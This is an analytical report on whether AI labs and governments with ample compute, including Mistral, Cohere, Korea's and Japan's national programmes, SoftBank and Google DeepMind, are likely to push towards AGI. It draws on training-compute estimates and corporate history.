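Mistral, in Paris, has the researchers that Humain lacks. Former employees of DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. He said this before reasoning models and coding agents, so he may think differently now. But someone who wanted to recruit people to build AGI probably wouldn't say this, so by the first test Mistral is unlikely to race.

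Mistral has raised much less money than the Chinese leaders. Its September 2025 round, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, brought in 1.7 billion euros, about a tenth of DeepSeek's total by late 2026. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and said it aimed for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027, which is the size of Stargate UAE's first instalment.

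Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Its predecessor, released ten months earlier, had 675 billion, of which 41 billion were active. If we assume Mistral trained the new model on 30 trillion tokens, training took about $8.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which 13,800 such chips could do in roughly eight days. Those chips could train a model with 800 billion active parameters in a little over four months if Mistral used them for nothing else.

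Mistral may still want larger models, but it has to repay the loan, so it can't easily stop selling capacity for four months. Its models' active parameters increased by about 20% in ten months, which suggests that Mistral is keeping them cheap to run. That suits European companies and governments that want to run the models on their own machines, but it would also suit a lab that was saving up for a larger model.

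Cohere, in Toronto, is easier to judge. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-invented the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, so the company surely understands the technology. It chose to sell to businesses, particularly those that want to keep their data on their own computers. Its Command A model, released in March 2025, had 111 billion parameters and could run on two GPUs. Co-founder Nick Frosst told The New York Times that year that today's technology wouldn't be enough to reach AGI. With more compute, Cohere might train better models for customers such as banks, but to pursue AGI as OpenAI does, it would also need a different view of the technology and probably different customers.

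### National models in Korea and Japan

South Korea has the most organised national programme. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver, SK Telecom, LG, the game company NCSoft and the start-up Upstage, to build foundation models with state-funded compute. It planned to eliminate teams at regular intervals and aimed for a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best.

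This is almost exactly a fast follower's target. A team aiming for 95% of the leader's score has to improve whenever the leader does, but it doesn't have to discover anything first.

The government also wanted a model that didn't depend on anybody abroad, as the first elimination showed in January 2026. Naver lost its place because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, which broke the rule that teams must train their models from scratch. A government that mainly wanted the most capable system might have allowed this, because reusing a good free component is efficient.

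Korea is buying far more chips than its language models need. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs, with about 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. Samsung planned to use its share in chip manufacturing, Hyundai in cars, factories and robots, and SK partly in a cloud for industry. Samsung and SK also make the memory that AI chips need and have agreed to supply OpenAI's Stargate, so if somebody else builds AGI, it will very likely run on Korean memory.

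The table compares the first Korean models, which SK Telecom and LG released around the start of 2026, with later models from Abu Dhabi and Paris. Later rounds of the Korean programme may have produced larger models.

| Model | Developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | 33 billion | 10 trillion | $2.0\times10^{24}$ |
| K-EXAONE | LG | 23 billion | 11 trillion | $1.5\times10^{24}$ |
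| K2-Horizon flagship | MBZUAI | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | $2.4\times10^{24}$ |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI | 32 billion | 24 trillion | $4.6\times10^{24}$ |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 49 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | $8.8\times10^{24}$ |

All of these models are close to the scale of DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and even Mistral's is less than a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The developers trained models of fairly similar size despite having very different access to chips, which suggests they are aiming at a similar product, one that works well in the local language and is affordable for a company to run. This similarity doesn't show what Korea's firms would do with their new GPUs, because the first-round models came too soon after the Nvidia announcement.

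Japan's government started later. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that it planned to support a new company that would build a domestic trillion-parameter model, partly for use in robots. The government would spend about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6 billion) over five years, less than DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up whose founders came largely from Google, is closer in spirit to an AGI lab. It has built systems that automate parts of scientific research. In 2025, with academic collaborators, it published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that do better on tests. Its score on a software-engineering benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. But the agent changed only the program around its language model, which somebody else had trained and which stayed the same throughout.

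Sakana treats needing little compute as a strength. For example, it combines existing models instead of training new ones. It is hard to know whether a hundred thousand chips would change this approach, because Sakana has never had close to that many. It has also been building a business with Japanese banks.

### SoftBank buys into someone else's attempt

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, often talks about artificial superintelligence, which he defines as AI 10,000 times as intelligent as a human. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for superintelligence within ten years.

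By February 2026 SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI for a stake of around 13%. To fund its AI investments, it sold other assets, including its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. Son clearly passes the first and third tests, since he controls SoftBank's strategy and OpenAI was years from making a profit when he invested. He also does better than Eddie Wu on the fourth, because he sold valuable holdings to pay for these investments.

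The second test doesn't really apply, because OpenAI decides how to use its chips. SoftBank has a subsidiary that trains Japanese-language models and owns the chip designer Arm, but these efforts are small beside the OpenAI stake. The $65 billion is more than two and a half times the cost, at American prices, of servers equal to all the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Son could have funded a Japanese lab on that scale, but he might have struggled to staff it, and he may have thought OpenAI was more likely to succeed.

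SoftBank's belief in ASI has led it to fund an existing American lab rather than create a new contender. If Son had more compute, it would probably go to the same lab, since SoftBank is also a partner in Stargate. An investor with a large share in a leading lab has less reason to fund a rival, unless it fears losing access to what the lab builds. The Gulf funds that own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have a weaker form of this incentive.

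### Is sovereign AI a step towards AGI?

Governments use "sovereign AI" to mean national control over models and data. This can mean training a model domestically, as in Korea, or only running a foreign one on computers inside the country. Amin calls Humain "completely independent, resilient and sovereign", although it runs on American chips and offers an Arabic model from a Chinese lab. Humain was due to offer a model with 3 trillion parameters in December 2026, and Amin spoke of "bringing" it to Saudi Arabia, which sounds more like hosting than training.

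A model can satisfy most of these aims without being the best. A ministry worried that a foreign supplier will switch off its service needs an adequate model that nobody can take away, and free models from Alibaba or DeepSeek make that easier to get. When quality matters more, even governments that promote sovereign AI may choose an American product. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the UAE's state oil company, which already had a system built on a 70-billion-parameter model, signed up in November 2026 to use OpenAI's platform to coordinate its operations.

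There is a reasonable case that sovereign AI will lead to AGI anyway. A country that trains its own models learns to run clusters, prepare data and keep a team together, all of which it would need for a larger attempt. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, expects the market to consolidate around "a few predominant models" (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). A government that believed this, and also believed that AGI was close, might decide that it had to own one of those models, because the leader could refuse to sell its most capable systems and a model at 95% of the frontier might not be an adequate substitute.

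The budgets don't suggest that governments have reached that conclusion. Japan's plan comes to about $1.2 billion a year, and Korea has spread its chips among factories, cars and cloud computing. Mistral, which sells sovereign AI to other countries as well as to France, agreed with Humain in 2026 to develop it in the Middle East, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. The deal could usefully combine French researchers with Saudi chips, but so far it looks like a way to build services for the region.

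The Gulf rulers are the most likely to change course, because they could redirect money and chips without asking shareholders or voters. But before then, the American clause may force G42 to choose between keeping its current ownership and keeping its supply of chips. Andrew Leber of Tulane University told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" G42's sovereign AI business, since US law would then apply to its customers' data. It would also make the Gulf company with the best access to chips an American firm.

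## What did Google and DeepMind do when they had the compute?

Google had plenty of compute for years before OpenAI became famous, so its history is a rare test of whether compute leads a company to push for AGI. It began running its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its data centres in 2015, and its researchers published the transformer in 2017. It also owned DeepMind, a London lab whose founders had set out to build AGI. Yet it was OpenAI, with far less money, that published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

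A lack of money doesn't explain this. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on what GPT-3 meant for AI, puts the cost of training the model at about $5 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had free cash flow of $42.8 billion that year, or roughly $5 million an hour.

A lack of chips doesn't explain it either. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train (one is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations a second). AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017, took an estimated 1,860. OpenAI's researchers had found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. Branwen uses this version of the relationship, with $C$ in petaflop/s-days:

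$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's compute and 1.79 for AlphaGo Zero's. DeepMind had therefore spent enough compute on one board game to train a language model with a loss only about 3% higher than GPT-3's. It probably could have built such a model by 2019, but not in 2017, when the transformer was a few months old and nobody had the data or software ready.

### DeepMind's route to AGI

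DeepMind's founders wanted AGI from the start. In a Stanford interview in June 2026 (McDowell, 2026), Demis Hassabis recalled that the business plan he took to investors in 2010 had two steps: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. He explained that the first step meant building AGI. The company had only a couple of million dollars at first, and for months its system couldn't win a single point at the video game Pong.

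Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for around $650 million, largely to get resources. According to ChinaTalk, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page told him he could spend the best years of his career building up resources like Google's, or use Google's and start the real work at once. Facebook had offered more money, but according to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

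Google paid for DeepMind's research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, more than a hundred times what GPT-3 cost to train, but it spent its money mostly on games and science. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that games have clear objectives and let a system practise safely many times. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he started AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, another problem with a clear objective.

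Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, points out in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* that training GPT-3 didn't "solve" anything in the way that DeepMind had solved Go. The formula above could predict the loss, but nobody knew what a model with a loss of 1.73 would be able to do. Godwin adds that people at DeepMind valued papers in leading journals, and that such an organization would hesitate to put large resources into a project that reviewers might dismiss as engineering. He also thinks OpenAI was more willing to take a large risk, and he rules out a lack of skill or resources at DeepMind as explanations.

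DeepMind wanted AGI and used its compute to pursue it, but it had a different theory of how to get there. So it is not an example of a company that had compute and no interest in AGI.

*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a forum post written after GPT-4's release, suggests another motive. It argues that DeepMind helped lead the hype about AGI from about 2013 to 2016, then talked about AGI less to avoid making the research more attractive to others. That could explain some of DeepMind's silence, but it doesn't explain the choice of projects very well, because DeepMind could have trained a large language model in secret and later did.

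DeepMind's founders also tried to get more control over their work. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Hassabis told his staff in April 2021 that the talks with Google had failed, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research. The sale had given DeepMind compute, but Google, which made most of its money from advertising, still had the final say.

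### The chatbots Google kept to itself

Google had a good chatbot, Meena, almost three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020. The chatbot had 2.6 billion parameters, and human judges found 79% of its replies sensible and specific, compared with 86% for people and 56% for the best rival chatbot. Google declined to offer even a research demonstration, citing safety and bias.

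Meena's successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and took slightly more compute to train than GPT-3. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on both chatbots, pressed for a public release. Executives refused several times and told them at least once that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 to found Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began letting small numbers of people try limited demonstrations of LaMDA.

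Safety was probably a real concern, since early chatbots made things up and could be offensive. But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Search advertising brought in 57% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and each answer costs more to produce. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google risked more damage to its reputation than a start-up did, according to CNBC. When Google's chatbot Bard made a factual mistake in an advertisement in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value.

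All of these motives led to the same decision, so the decision can't show which one mattered most. They all involved the risk of damaging Google's existing business, and OpenAI had almost no business to damage.

### Did Google lack conviction?

Branwen argued in 2020 that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, had the hardware, budgets and people to overtake OpenAI, but lacked the conviction. OpenAI's leaders believed the scaling hypothesis, the idea that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions of it and increasingly intelligent behaviour will emerge. In Branwen's account, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea, while DeepMind held a weaker version of it. DeepMind expected to have to invent the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding a brain module by module. Each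 module might need a lot of compute, but compute alone wouldn't produce the next one.

The argument also explains why OpenAI, the poorer laboratory, made the bet. It could never have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's methods, so it lost little by trying something else. DeepMind had a rich parent company and thought its lead was safe, so it could be patient. On this view, having plenty of compute may even have made DeepMind less likely to make such a bet.

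Branwen was unsure about Chinese AI companies. They seemed interested in AGI and less hostile to the idea than Western researchers were, but money for surveillance and e-commerce was so plentiful that other work suffered. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen judged the samples from large Chinese models generally underwhelming, which fits the small amount of compute used to train most of them.

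Branwen's claim about Google was a testable prediction, and part of it soon failed. On 26 October 2020 the essay noted that, apart from GPT-3, no ordinary dense model was larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Within weeks DeepMind was training Gopher, which was sixteen times larger. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reports that Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020. DeepMind kept it private for a year, so outsiders could easily conclude that nothing was happening. Google Brain followed in April 2022 with PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

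The table shows what each company trained. The figures for GPT-4 and Gemini are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training FLOP | First outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | June 2020, by invitation |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | $3.6\times10^{23}$ | August 2022, limited demonstrations |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | $5.0\times10^{23}$ | None |
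| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | $2.5\times10^{24}$ | March 2023 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | March 2023 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | $5\times10^{25}$ | February 2024 |

Google was scaling up its models before ChatGPT, and by the spring of 2022 it had probably used more compute to train a language model than anyone else in the world. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* acknowledges that both of Google's laboratories were by then making scale a priority. DeepMind also improved the theory of scaling by showing that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Its Chinchilla model, from March 2022, used the same training compute as Gopher but performed better, with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the text.

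But Branwen was right that OpenAI's conviction was stronger. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with about eight times PaLM's compute. Google had the means to do the same but didn't. DeepMind also kept looking for alternatives to scale. Alongside Gopher, it described a second system that looks up relevant passages of text while it runs. *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* quotes a claim that this system matched GPT-3 with 7 billion parameters and less than a tenth of the training compute.

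The timing suggests that GPT-3 prompted much of Google's scaling. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark about the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. Gopher is good evidence that GPT-3 had this effect on DeepMind, although DeepMind may have been planning a large model before GPT-3 was released in May 2020.

### What ChatGPT changed

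ChatGPT showed executives and investors what GPT-3 had shown researchers. Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 it merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. Branwen had predicted in 2022 that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later called this prediction the essay's most important mistake.

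The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind ended work on a successor to Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, according to a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) says that Hassabis moved researchers from both labs onto shared code and set them defined goals, using a "strike team" method he had learned in the video game industry. Before the merger, Google had split its talent and chips between the two labs, and each trained its own models. China's talent and chips are split among a dozen companies that no single chief executive has the power to merge.

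Gemini 1.0 Ultra came twenty months after PaLM and used about twenty times as much compute. At the industry's usual growth rate of fourfold a year, the increase would have been tenfold. Alphabet's capex rose more slowly at first, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then to $52.5 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. ChatGPT changed how Google used its existing chips within months, but the effect on its total budget wasn't clear for more than a year. If a Chinese company suddenly got access to more chips, its research plans might similarly show what it intended well before its capex did.

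By November 2025 Gemini 3 led its rivals on many benchmarks, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. Google had been late to both large language models and chatbots, but it had caught up in about three years.

### Google falls behind again

Google then lost its lead while it was spending more than ever. It promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026 and missed three deadlines. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One of them said the mistakes began in summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company needed to improve at coding and agents.

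In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) put Google about six months behind the frontier in coding. Alphabet's free cash flow had just turned negative for the first time since it listed its shares in 2004, meaning it spent more cash than its operations generated. But as with Alibaba, some of this spending is for cloud customers, and Google's cloud revenue had grown by 82%. One customer is Anthropic, which announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPU chips. A company determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to supply so many chips to one of its strongest rivals.

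Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also has applications, a cloud business and chips. Alibaba also has all three.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis handed the day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, who reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Hassabis became Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*. ChinaTalk's report that he had resigned from Google is wrong. Dean left the same day with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, which will get investment and compute from Google.

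The change makes it harder to say what Google is aiming for. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was close and wanted to focus on the larger questions it raises. Kavukcuoglu also called AGI the destination, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Albergotti's sources say the move had been at least a year in the making and that nobody forced Hassabis out. But Google Cloud's leaders welcomed the move, and Cai's source expected Kavukcuoglu to focus Gemini more on products. Some former colleagues said Hassabis had put science ahead of revenue and even made a Nobel Prize a business objective, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

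Google later shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. A few bad months in 2026 therefore don't show that Google has stopped trying to lead, though they do show that a company with ample compute can fall behind the frontier if it chooses the wrong priorities.

### Four conditions besides compute

Google's history suggests that four things affect whether a company with plenty of compute will push for AGI.

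Belief in scaling affects what a company does with its chips. DeepMind believed in AGI throughout, but it didn't train a very large language model until GPT-3 had shown what one could do. A chief executive who promises AGI may still use the chips for something other than large language models if he thinks AGI will come from work on robots, proteins or factory data.

How a company uses its compute depends on the beliefs of the people who control its budget. Hassabis could choose DeepMind's projects, but he couldn't commit all of Google's compute to them. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes and, according to the *Book review*, understood the future of AI better than Pichai did. But they were not active enough at the company to use that control to counter Pichai's focus on the nearer term. Brin has since come back to work on Gemini.

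Google held back its chatbots partly because it feared for its main business, and the same fear gave it a reason to hurry once ChatGPT threatened search. By one engineer's account, this fear later drew Google towards chat when coding mattered more. A company that fears for its business may build AI, but it will build what protects that business, which may not be what leads to AGI.

A rival's demonstration seems to have had the strongest effect, because the other conditions had been in place for years before Google changed its behaviour. But the demonstration had to reach the right people. GPT-3 persuaded enough researchers for DeepMind to train Gopher, but Google reorganised only in response to a product with millions of users.

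| | Google before 2023 | Google since 2023 | DeepMind before the merger | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in scaling | Strong in some teams | Strong | Partial, stronger from late 2020 | Plans much larger models | Strong, but expects to need new ideas too |
| Control of the budget | Pichai, with the founders mostly absent | Pichai, with Brin active again | Google | Eddie Wu and the board of a listed company | Liang Wenfeng |
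| Business at risk | Search advertising | Search advertising | Little of its own | Shopping, though the cloud gains from AI | Almost none |
| Rival's demonstration | GPT-3, which convinced some researchers | ChatGPT | GPT-3 | ChatGPT, then DeepSeek's R1 | ChatGPT, but it had bought chips earlier |
| Use of compute | Large models, little released | Frontier models, products and cloud customers | Games and science, then Gopher | Qwen, products and cloud customers | Mostly research and training |

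Alibaba, with its large older business and its cloud business, looks most like Google as it has been since 2023. If the resemblance holds, Alibaba with enough compute would train models at or near the frontier, but fall behind whenever its other businesses took priority. It would be unlikely to risk the whole company on AGI.

Alibaba may have less to fear than Google did. A shopping assistant that picks the best product could hurt Taobao, since merchants pay to have their goods seen. But shoppers would still have to buy the product somewhere. Alibaba put its own assistant into its shopping business without waiting for a crisis.

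### Liang and Hassabis

DeepSeek is closer to DeepMind in spirit, and ChinaTalk compares their founders. Liang and Hassabis both see AGI as their life's work and have put research ahead of products. Both have also given away results they could have sold. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that AlphaFold's 200 million protein structures could have been hugely valuable if kept private, but that one organization could have explored only a small part of what they made possible.

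The biggest difference between DeepMind and DeepSeek is ownership. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google to get compute, and ChinaTalk describes his disappointment that Google's headquarters saw him as just another employee. Liang has kept control of DeepSeek, so he can make financing decisions that a division of Google couldn't. When the minutes of his meeting with investors leaked, he was reportedly so angry that he paused a funding round and delayed DeepSeek's stock-market listing.

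Liang is also more hopeful about combining research with business. He told investors that a worthy mission helps a good company earn money, and he admires Bell Labs, the American telephone company's laboratory where scientists invented the transistor. Hassabis believed something similar in 2014. Hassabis's experience suggests that the arrangement works until the funders urgently need something else, as Google did after ChatGPT. Liang's new shareholders can't overrule him, but they can refuse to provide more money if DeepSeek comes to need tens of billions of dollars for chips.

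The two men's research views may matter too. Liang thinks continual learning depends mainly on ideas, much as DeepMind once believed that AGI depended on finding the right algorithms. With plenty of chips, DeepSeek would probably train a much larger model, but it might also keep many of its best people on small experiments. To outsiders, that could look like a lack of ambition, as it did at DeepMind.

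### How far the comparison goes

The comparison with Google before 2023 is weak in one important way. Google had to act on a theory that most researchers doubted, while a Chinese company today has more reason to believe in scaling because it can see what large models do and how much customers pay for them. Chinese companies made no big bet on scaling before ChatGPT, but that is no worse a sign than Google's hesitation, and Google changed course within months.

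But ChatGPT showed that large language models are useful without demonstrating AGI. A company can follow the leaders to the frontier by relying on their conviction. To go beyond it, the company would again have to spend heavily on something unproven, and Google's record before 2023 would then be the better guide to what it would do.

The bet has also become far more expensive. Training GPT-3 cost as much as Alphabet's income for an hour, so when Google realised its mistake, it could fix it without asking anyone for money. Matching the servers Anthropic had at the end of 2025 would cost almost 5,000 times as much as training GPT-3, and most Chinese developers would need to convince investors first. DeepSeek and Moonshot may now believe in the bet but lack the money, the reverse of Google's position in 2020. Google also designs its own chips, whereas DeepSeek has to take what others will sell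 it. Huawei apparently allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest chips.

Finally, Google is one company. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from a few trials, estimates the chance of success next time as

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. It gives one half before any trials. If Google's failure to lead before 2023 counts as one trial without a push, the estimate for a similar company falls only to one third. If its behaviour since then counts as one trial with a push, the estimate for a company that has seen ChatGPT rises only to two thirds, and it is debatable whether a company that protects its search business and sells chips to Anthropic counts as a success at all.

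Microsoft and Facebook add a little evidence. Both had the money to train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but neither did so first. Microsoft instead invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Facebook published a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022, two years after OpenAI. But both companies recruited from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers as Google, so they are not independent cases. All three were also large, profitable, established American companies, which makes them a better guide to Alibaba and Tencent than to DeepSeek.
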